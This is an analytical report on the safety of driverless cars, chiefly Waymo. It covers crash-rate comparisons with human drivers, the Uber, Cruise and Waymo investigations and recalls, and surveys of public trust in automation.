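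San Francisco's baseline is still somewhat suspect. Waymo's injury rate barely changes between Phoenix (0.56) and San Francisco (0.67), while the human baseline rises from 1.95 to 6.71. Either Waymo copes extremely well with whatever makes the city so dangerous for human drivers, or the baseline is too high. Airbag deployments are a useful check because Waymo doesn't correct them for under-reporting, and its San Francisco rate for those is 84 percent lower than the human rate. Even in the combination in the table least favorable to Waymo, its rate is about half the human rate, so the size of its advantage is more uncertain than whether it has one.

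### The crashes that remain

Waymo's advantage varies widely by crash type. The table lists the main types of injury crash in its data to June 2026.

| Injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
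| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% lower |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% lower |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. This is probably because a car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but has less control over the driver behind. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of striking another vehicle from behind was 91 percent lower than the human rate, while its rate of being struck was only 40 percent lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

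The preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares how crashes divide among types. This does not require mileage, so the study can include every company that files under the Standing General Order. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into the categories that NHTSA uses for a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covers 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, and the main results use those with no driver on board.

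Two types of crash consistently made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The ranges reflect different definitions of how serious a crash must be to count. The model classified only 74 percent of crashes correctly where Jang could check it, but its errors made the difference in single-vehicle crashes look smaller. The result for turning crashes is less certain because the companies' structured data don't allow a direct check.

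In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, automated cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Abrupt braking would also cause a car to be struck more often, which would make this ratio overstate how well the car drives. Jang found no sign of that in rear-end crashes, where automated cars were stationary at impact about as often as human-driven ones. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, however, the automated car was stationary 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for human drivers. Other drivers may have misjudged the gap, or the automated car may have stopped somewhere awkward, but the figures don't show which.

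The results on pedestrians and cyclists matter most to people who never chose to ride in a driverless car, but Waymo's figures for these groups lack outside confirmation. Waymo reports 7 crashes with pedestrians where 93 were expected, which is strong evidence of a reduction if the baseline is sound. But Teoh and colleagues had only one reportable driverless crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to confirm Waymo's result. Their estimate for cyclists ranges from 62 percent below the human rate to almost four times that rate.

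### Fault and insurance claims

Waymo's crash comparison deliberately doesn't assign fault, so it includes crashes that other drivers may have caused. For Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, a journalist read the reports on 45 major crashes and attributed most of them to human error. The crash that was arguably most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a mechanical failure in Austin, where a front wheel came off and the passenger suffered a minor injury. Teoh and colleagues considered Waymo the primary contributor in 5 of its 64 reportable driverless crashes and possibly the primary contributor in another 5.

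These judgements rely on descriptions that the operator wrote, and Jang's study shows how such descriptions can influence a reader. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Given only the descriptions, the language model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in just 7 of these crashes, although it was instructed to ignore blame and go by the points of contact. People may resist the framing better, but they worked from the same descriptions.

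Insurance claims are a separate source of evidence about who was responsible for a crash, because a third-party liability claim seeks payment from the driver or company that may be liable for the damage. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, led a peer-reviewed study of such claims over 3.8 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 76 percent less frequent than for human drivers from comparable postcodes, and there were no bodily injury claims.

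In a second study, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, respectively. This second comparison helps answer the objection that Waymo's cars do well only because they are new and have modern safety equipment. The study was still under peer review when Waymo last described it on its safety page.

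Insurance claims don't depend on the police or the Standing General Order, so their agreement with the crash counts gives those counts some support. But the claims aren't fully independent evidence, because Waymo took part in the research and three of the six people who wrote the first study also wrote papers on the company's crash record. Quartz (2026) reports that critics have called for more independent evaluations. An analysis by insurers without Waymo's involvement would help meet that demand.

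### Empty cars

An empty driverless taxi has no one inside to injure in a crash, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Nearly half of the Waymos in IIHS's set of reportable driverless crashes were empty. Of the 31 crashes involving empty cars, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 involving occupied cars.

Jang found that 28.1 percent of driverless crashes above the severity threshold injured someone, compared with 65.6 percent of human crashes, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When Jang counted only occupied automated cars, 43.8 percent of the crashes injured someone and the gap shrank to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for (37.5 − 21.8) / 37.5, or about 42 percent, of the original gap. The adjustment is imperfect because cars carrying passengers may take different routes, at different times and speeds, from cars on their way to a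 pickup.

The 42 percent applies to how often a crash injures someone, not to how often cars crash, so it would be wrong to subtract it from Waymo's 82 percent. As a rough estimate, if all of Waymo's crashes caused injuries as often as those of occupied cars in Jang's data, its injury rate would rise by a factor of 43.8 / 28.1, from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, still 72 percent below the human baseline.

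Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Since airbag deployments are down by about as much as injuries, it argues, empty cars can't explain most of the improvement. The airbag figures are the stronger part of this reply, because they don't depend on how many people were on board. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 54 single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment, and Waymo had none.

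Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to injury may benefit the public, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel out the benefit. At Waymo's reported injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five times the miles they replace before the number of injury crashes rose.

### What the comparison leaves out

The published baselines cover surface streets, so they can't show how safely Waymo drives on freeways, where it still has few miles. It operates in cities with almost no snow, and its crash figures combine data from many software versions. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens to injure nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus.

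Even on surface streets, Waymo and human drivers may not have driven on the same kinds of road. In the IIHS data, 48 percent of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. No Waymo crash happened where the limit was above 45 mph, but at least a fifth of human crashes did. These shares of crashes don't measure where the cars drove, but they suggest that the human comparison included more fast roads. Waymo's adjustment by area probably removes part of this difference, because its cars drive mostly in dense districts. Some of the difference would remain if Waymo favours the quiet streets in districts that also have fast ones.

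The baseline also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is the right comparison for judging whether a city with Waymos has fewer injuries than it would otherwise have, but a weak test of whether a car drives as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues stress that a lower crash rate than the human average doesn't by itself make a deployment safe. Waymo would also like a comparison with sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles sober and impaired people drive in each city. Removing impaired and distracted drivers would shrink Waymo's advantage by an unknown amount. The advantage would disappear only if the remaining drivers' injury rate were at least 82 percent below the current baseline.

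### Tesla, Zoox and Baidu

Researchers cannot test any of these limits on another company's cars, because only Waymo publishes its mileage. The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, had 53 crashes in IIHS's final sample, of which 10 were or may have been reportable. Without Zoox's total mileage, we can't tell whether this record is good or bad. Even if Zoox released it, the 10 crashes wouldn't give a driverless rate, because they include crashes with a person supervising.

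Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period that IIHS studied. A fair crash rate for the service would count only driverless miles, excluding those with a Tesla employee on board and the far larger number that customers drive with Tesla's Level 2 system. Including supervised miles would credit the software for avoiding crashes that a person prevented.

Baidu's robotaxis operate mainly in China, where the American crash-reporting order doesn't apply. To compare them with Waymo's, researchers would need the miles driven, a common definition of a crash and a human baseline for Chinese streets. Comparing raw injury rates per mile between the two countries would mix differences in software quality with differences in traffic, roads and police reporting.

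Waymo's results don't show how safe any of these companies' cars are. For example, Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data, fewer than Waymo's 64. But IIHS couldn't calculate Cruise's crash rate because the company didn't publish comparable mileage. Cruise stopped driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

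Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving. They also want NHTSA to label the most complete record of each crash, limit how much of a description companies can redact, and grade injuries on the scale police use. Researchers could then update the comparison as soon as new data arrived, without reading hundreds of descriptions.

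## Investigations and recalls: failures that return after a fix

A crash rate shows how often a fleet crashes, but finding out why requires investigating individual cases. Investigators can use a car's recorded data to reconstruct what its sensors detected, what its software predicted and why the car acted as it did. They can then judge whether the failure was a fluke or something that every car with the same software would do in the same situation. If the company repairs the software, later cases show whether the repair worked.

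Investigators may also find a fault before it injures anyone. A single case can show how a failure happens but not how often, because it has no denominator.

### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report on the fatal Uber test crash. The car's sensors detected the woman it hit 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. But each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. The software's designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

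The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to prevent false alarms from causing sudden stops. During that second, the company relied on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Only one of the problems that led to the crash, the changing labels, was a failure to recognise an object. The others were design decisions that would have affected every car in the test fleet. Uber later changed the software, but it sold the business in 2020 without ever running a driverless service, so there is little evidence on whether the changes were enough.

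On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. According to a technical review by the engineering firm Exponent, the software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so it set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about six metres.

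Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door, so the rule would have looked fine in most tests. In its recall filing, which covered 950 cars, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would have one every two and a half weeks to six months. Cruise's fleet was much smaller, so its crash statistics could easily have included only this one case, which would not have shown that the fault was systematic.

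The case also shows how much investigators depend on the company for information. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports.

### School buses

All American states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its folding stop sign is extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus at the end of a side street. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and down the other side. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done the same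 thing before.

By 5 December, the Austin school district knew of 20 incidents involving Waymo vehicles in that school year and Atlanta's schools knew of six, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes one of the Austin cases, in which a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street.

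Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed not to block certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This had caused no known problems until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the path.

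No crash count would have revealed this fault. Waymo traced 12 citations to it, and none of the incidents involved a collision. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. At the fleet's pace, that is roughly 18 million miles, over which Waymo's usual rate would produce about a dozen injury crashes. Even at a hypothetical and alarming rate of one injured child per 100 such passes, the 12 passes would have added about 0.1 injury crashes to that dozen. The investigation found the fault and the release that introduced it, and showed that it could affect every car running that release.

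Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo sent its cars a software fix so that they no longer put getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. The Austin school district had asked the company to stop driving while students travel to and from school, and on 24 November an NHTSA official asked whether it would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined because it believed the fix was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

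There were already signs that the problem would continue. The school district told CBS News that the 20th Austin citation came after Waymo had said the problem was fixed. The 12 citations in the recall filing also cover fewer than half of the 26 incidents the two school systems had counted. Some of the others may not have led to a citation, but some probably had a different cause that the correction wouldn't have removed.

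An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 also involved remote assistance, the staff who answer a driverless car's questions from a distance. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Michigan answered no. The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

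The car had behaved correctly until a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. Remote assistance is supposed to cover situations that the software can't resolve, so a wrong answer removes a protection when the car is relying on it. The preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent answered no. The agent may have had a poor view, had too little time, or made a mistake, and each would need a different remedy. Retraining the network would address none of them, but Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a bus.

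Human drivers didn't do well that morning either. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus, five were passenger vehicles other than the Waymo, and four went by while the Waymo was waiting for its answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether a recall's remedy had worked. Reuters reported that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the fix. NHTSA also wants to know what caused the later incidents. The causes could include the original fault, mistakes by remote staff and failures not yet identified.

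Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. In late 2025 it received 12 citations in about seven weeks for one fault alone. At that pace, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and the query. Receiving none is very unlikely to be luck, provided that the cars met as many buses and schools looked for violations as carefully as before. But a citation requires somebody to record the car and report it, so there may have been more violations than citations. Waymo's statement is also consistent with NHTSA's concern, because it doesn't cover about four months after the correction, when the cars could still have been passing buses.

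### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The table lists the incidents Waymo later reported to NHTSA in which its cars entered construction zones or closed lanes. The April and May figures come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the October and November figures come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

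| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled planned closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Paused freeway service, updated the software and recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Kept freeway service running |
| 9 November | 3 | Paused freeway service two days later and filed another recall |

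In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs that closed a ramp. In the Bay Area, seven cars with the same software drove between the cones separating a closed lane from the one beside it. Waymo said that in the May incidents the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A passenger in another May incident told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs while police chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

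The June update made cars better at recognising construction zones, gave the zones higher priority and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. This precaution depends on the same ability that had failed, because a car that doesn't recognise a zone won't slow down for it. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures, which helps only when it knows about them in advance, and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that enters a zone.

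Remote help is less useful at speed. The car in Austin could at least wait beside the bus for its answer, but Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, points out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delay becomes a serious problem at 70 mph. A car at that speed covers 31 metres per second, so it would travel over 150 metres if an agent took five seconds to look at the scene and answer.

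Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its filing, and *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return in late July. The repair lasted only a few months. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on a freeway in the city, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

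On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV noted that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. The ban will last until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but kept testing there with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

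Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers reports that they appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers and emergency staff who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signals until something blocked its view of the officer. A person would assume that an officer who disappears behind a van is still there and that the last instruction still applies. Waymo finished updating the cars for the manual traffic control recall on 6 November. Some reports said that a freeway fix was already out, but they may have confused the two recalls.

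It isn't clear how badly the June repair failed. The autumn incidents may have had the same causes as those in May, or the repair may have fixed those causes and left others that produce similar incidents. Waymo also added freeway service in Austin in September, and more freeway miles could lead to more incidents even if the cars were getting better. To separate these possibilities, investigators would need to know how many construction zones the cars had handled correctly before and after the update, but the recall filing lists only the failures.

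### Floods, a child in Santa Monica and Tesla's robotaxis

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The mistake was in how the car responded to a correct warning, so a better detector would not have prevented it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it narrowed the ODD with weather controls and map changes that kept cars away from faster roads that might flood. Those limits were already in place in May, when CBS News says the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because robotaxis were entering flooded streets. Either the limits missed some places where water collects, or the cars were also entering water on slower roads.

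In the Santa Monica case, on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. It said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and estimated from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

If those figures are right, the car reacted very well. But NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) concerns whether the car was cautious enough for a street with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison can't settle this if the model driver starts at the speed the car had chosen, as it does in the company's scenario tests. A careful parent might have been driving there at 10 mph. NHTSA is also examining what the car did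 after the impact, the stage at which Cruise's car failed.

In June 2025, days after Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin, NHTSA also asked Tesla about videos that seemed to show its cars braking abruptly and using the wrong lane. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, one day after the car's launch in Austin. A separate investigation from October 2025 concerns traffic violations by cars using Tesla's Level 2 system. Opening an investigation is not a finding of fault, but without published mileage, individual cases make up most of the public evidence about Tesla's robotaxis.

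### Two readings of the record

Most of these events injured nobody, so they barely affect Waymo's strong crash record, even when they happened after the company announced a fix.

Regulators treat these events as hazards and act without waiting for a death. The people in danger are schoolchildren and road workers who never chose to depend on the cars. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, approved of the freeway restriction and called the incidents concerning. A failure that returns after a repair is also evidence about the company's testing. Waymo validated its school-bus correction and judged it sufficient, but its cars kept passing school buses. That is a reason to examine the company's next repair more closely, even if it addresses a different problem.

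The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state highway safety offices, argues that people should judge the technology by its record over millions of miles rather than by single videos. Videos are a biased sample because people film robotaxis that do something odd, while almost nobody shares a clip of one waiting correctly behind a bus, or of the five human drivers who passed the same bus in Austin. According to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, and Waymo replied that they were largely isolated. A fleet that provides over half a million trips a week could produce hundreds of alarming clips and still be safer than the drivers it replaces.

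The GHSA's advice is sound for judging whether the cars reduce injuries overall, but much less useful for the freeway cases. News reports on the ban often cited Waymo's figure of 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, but that figure covers only surface streets.

Waymo says that none of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November led to a collision, but 11 incidents are too few to show that the risk is low. If each incursion independently had a 24 percent chance of ending in a collision, all 11 would still end without one about 5 percent of the time. The record therefore can't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a collision risk of nearly one in four per incursion. The true risk is probably much lower, since the cars can still detect and avoid people and vehicles inside a closed lane.

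The two readings conflict less when each is limited to the roads and conditions its evidence covers. California stopped Waymo from driving on freeways but let it continue on surface streets, where its crash record is strong. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a local station that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often can't understand context, and both claims fit the evidence.

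A low crash rate still doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place. Once investigators have found that a car may pull away from a school bus while children are crossing, it is more useful to compare the car with the same car after a working repair than with human drivers. Some human drivers also pass school buses, which is a reason to enforce the law against them as well. The most informative figures for judging the repair would be how many stopped buses and closed lanes the cars meet under each software version, and how many they handle correctly.

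## Surveys and driver studies: whether people's trust matches performance

Most people decide whether to get into a driverless car, or step out in front of one, without having read a recall filing or a crash comparison. They rely on what they believe about the car, and they may trust it more or less than its performance warrants.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), reviewed decades of research on this problem. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could get hurt. Reliance is behaviour, and it doesn't always follow trust. A passenger who distrusts a robotaxi may still take it at 2 a.m. because nothing else is running.

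Lee and See use "overtrust" to mean trust that exceeds what a system can do, which leads people to misuse the system. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't notice that their automated navigation had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People who trust a system too little may refuse to use it even when it would help them, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. On the road, overtrust produces crashes that investigators can examine. Distrust also causes deaths if automated cars are safer than human drivers, but nobody can identify which people would have survived if they had let the car drive.

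People's overall level of trust should match the machine's ability. Their trust should also change when that ability changes, which Lee and See call resolution, and be specific to a function or situation. Someone with well-matched trust might ride in a Waymo on a dry city street but refuse to ride in it through freeway roadworks.

### What people say about riding

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). It found that 71 percent would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, 16 percent would be somewhat comfortable, and 7 percent would be extremely or very comfortable. Batur and Pendyala (2026), in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 adults at about the same time and found that 24.7 percent would be somewhat or very comfortable riding alone.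 This is close to the 23 percent of Pew's respondents who would be at least somewhat comfortable.

The figure is lower when the question is about trust. Kelley Blue Book reported that 13 percent of 888 adults surveyed by the motoring association AAA said they would trust a self-driving car.

People elsewhere are wary too. The Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) reports that 29 percent of 1,053 Londoners supported robotaxis in the city and 42 percent opposed them. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains* found that Britons were the most uneasy, at 73 percent. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (2026) describes that figure as discomfort with allowing the cars on British roads, but its table shows that the question was about riding in one. In the same table, 43 percent of people in Singapore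 were comfortable with the idea, compared with 20 percent in Britain.

YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 American adults, contrasts most sharply with the crash record. Sixty-five percent said a car driven by an average person is currently safer to ride in, and 7 percent said a driverless car is. Yet IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer reportable crashes than human drivers.

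Most Americans' distrust of driverless cars is probably unwarranted for a Waymo on the surface streets of Phoenix. But YouGov asked about "a driverless car", which could be any company's, and 59 percent of respondents said their town had no driverless taxis. Someone in Minneapolis who pictures a driverless car on her own street in January has good reason to prefer a human driver, because nobody has published evidence that any driverless car is safe there. Whether a respondent's attitude is warranted depends on the company, roads and weather she had in mind, and pollsters rarely ask about these.

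Trends over time are a little more informative. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled as Safety Concerns and Trust Gaps* (2026) reports an index of comfort and willingness to buy, based this year on 2,898 vehicle owners. The index was 39 out of 100 in both 2024 and 2026, although the share of owners who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43 to 58 percent. Waymo's driverless mileage grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and June 2026. Confidence that stays flat while evidence accumulates looks like poor resolution, though many of these owners may never have seen the evidence.

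The same owners' trust did depend on the task. Among them, 54 percent had high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food, but only 31 percent had high trust in one to transport children. This is sensible, because a failure with children on board could do far more harm.

### Riders and everyone else

People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more positive about them than people who haven't. Pew found that 40 percent of riders, but only 5 percent of non-riders, would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72 percent of riders and 21 percent of non-riders were comfortable with riding alone.

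Some of this gap must come from who chooses to ride. People who were already comfortable are more likely to book a robotaxi, and Batur and Pendyala's riders are disproportionately young, male, well-educated and well-off. J.D. Power (2024) found that confidence was 76 percent among riders, 34 percent among non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20 percent in the general population. Living near the cars therefore can't account for most of the difference between riders and the general population, but the figures don't separate the effect of riding from the choice to ride.

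Asking riders whether they changed their minds is a more direct way to measure a ride's effect on opinion. In a survey by Cox Automotive, which sells services to the car trade, 83 percent of riders said the ride had improved their opinion, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). But they were recalling their earlier opinion, and Cox's sample is unusual because about one in five had ridden in a robotaxi, compared with 5 percent in Pew's sample and 7 percent in Batur and Pendyala's.

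Even if the ride changes people's minds, it gives them almost no evidence about safety. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car with ten times that rate would still complete 99.98 percent of five-mile trips without an injury crash. The passenger learns that the car is smooth, stops at red lights and does nothing alarming, which would rule out a terrible car, but she can't tell whether it is safer than a human driver. Riders may well have more accurate beliefs about Waymo than non-riders do, but the ride alone doesn't justify those beliefs.

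### People outside the car

Passengers who are nervous about driverless cars can order a taxi with a driver, but pedestrians and cyclists cannot choose which cars they share the road with. Their views therefore deserve more attention than most surveys give them. The table shows the share of people who told YouGov they would feel "very safe" or "somewhat safe" in each of three roles.

| Role | With human drivers | With driverless cars |
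|---|---|---|
| Passenger in the car | 81% | 29% |
| Pedestrian in the city | 65% | 27% |
| Driver in the city | 69% | 31% |

Pedestrians start with less trust because many people already feel unsafe walking near traffic. When YouGov asked which car is safer to meet at a crosswalk, 61 percent chose a car with an average driver and 11 percent chose a driverless car. Waymo's crash record suggests that the majority is wrong about its cars, although IIHS had too few pedestrian crashes to confirm this. Batur and Pendyala found that 22.0 percent of respondents were comfortable walking or biking near a driverless car, but they asked about both activities in one question, so pedestrians and cyclists can't be compared.

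The split between benefit and exposure is clearest for lorries. In JD Power's survey, self-driving vehicles that carry goods scored highest for comfort, but only 16 percent of people were comfortable sharing the road with a driverless semi-truck.

Pedestrians can also trust too much. Roughly one in five of Batur and Pendyala's respondents said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one, and riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to say so. Waymo built its pedestrian record among people who mostly treated its cars like any other traffic. If pedestrians begin stepping out with less room because they expect the car to stop, that record will predict their safety less well.

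### Supervising a car that is nearly always right

Driver assistance has the opposite problem from robotaxis. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on annual surveys of licensed drivers who know something about automation. Over the period, they grew more trusting of assistive technology such as Level 2, which still needs the driver's constant attention, and came to see it as safer. Their comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars fell.

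Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports an AAA finding that 22 percent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or Pilot Assist to drive without supervision, though drivers need to pay attention while using them. The names may have contributed to this belief, but the survey didn't test the same system under different names.

Knowing the rule doesn't solve the problem either. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising leads to attention fatigue and that many drivers trust the technology too much. An earlier IIHS study with MIT followed 20 volunteers for about a month. Those whose car could steer itself within its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. The sample was tiny, but the result is worrying because a test of new users on their first day would miss the effect.

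A disengaged driver also needs time to take back control. In simulator experiments, drivers usually take a few seconds to do this after an alert, and longer if they have been reading. At 70 mph, a car covers over 90 metres in three seconds. A Level 2 car may not give an alert at all, because its software can't warn about an obstacle it hasn't detected.

In an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in 2024, NHTSA concluded that the car's checks on driver engagement were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. This left a gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings, but crashes in updated cars led NHTSA to open another inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

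Better software can make this worse. Take two invented systems:

- The clumsy one makes a dangerous error every 10 miles. Its driver stays alert and misses 1 error in 10,000, so an error gets past both of them every 100,000 miles.
- The polished one makes a dangerous error every 2,000 miles, which for someone driving 30 miles a day is about once every two months. Its driver has stopped expecting errors and misses 1 in 20, so one gets through every 40,000 miles.

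The polished software is 200 times as reliable as the clumsy software, but the car and driver together are 2.5 times as dangerous with it than with the clumsy software. The polished software is certain to be safer, however inattentive the driver becomes, only if it errs less than once per 100,000 miles. The numbers could easily be different, but the example shows why a low error rate for Level 2 software is weak evidence of safety unless someone also measures the driver.

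Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take control of a driverless car if something goes wrong, and riders wanted this as much as non-riders. But a passenger who has been reading for twenty minutes would drive poorly in an emergency.

### How much safer is safe enough?

Marketplace reports that among people in Cox's survey who had never ridden in a robotaxi, 64 percent would want one to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. The survey did not define "significantly," which could mean 20 percent fewer crashes or 90 percent fewer. Respondents might also give different answers for scratched bumpers and for deaths.

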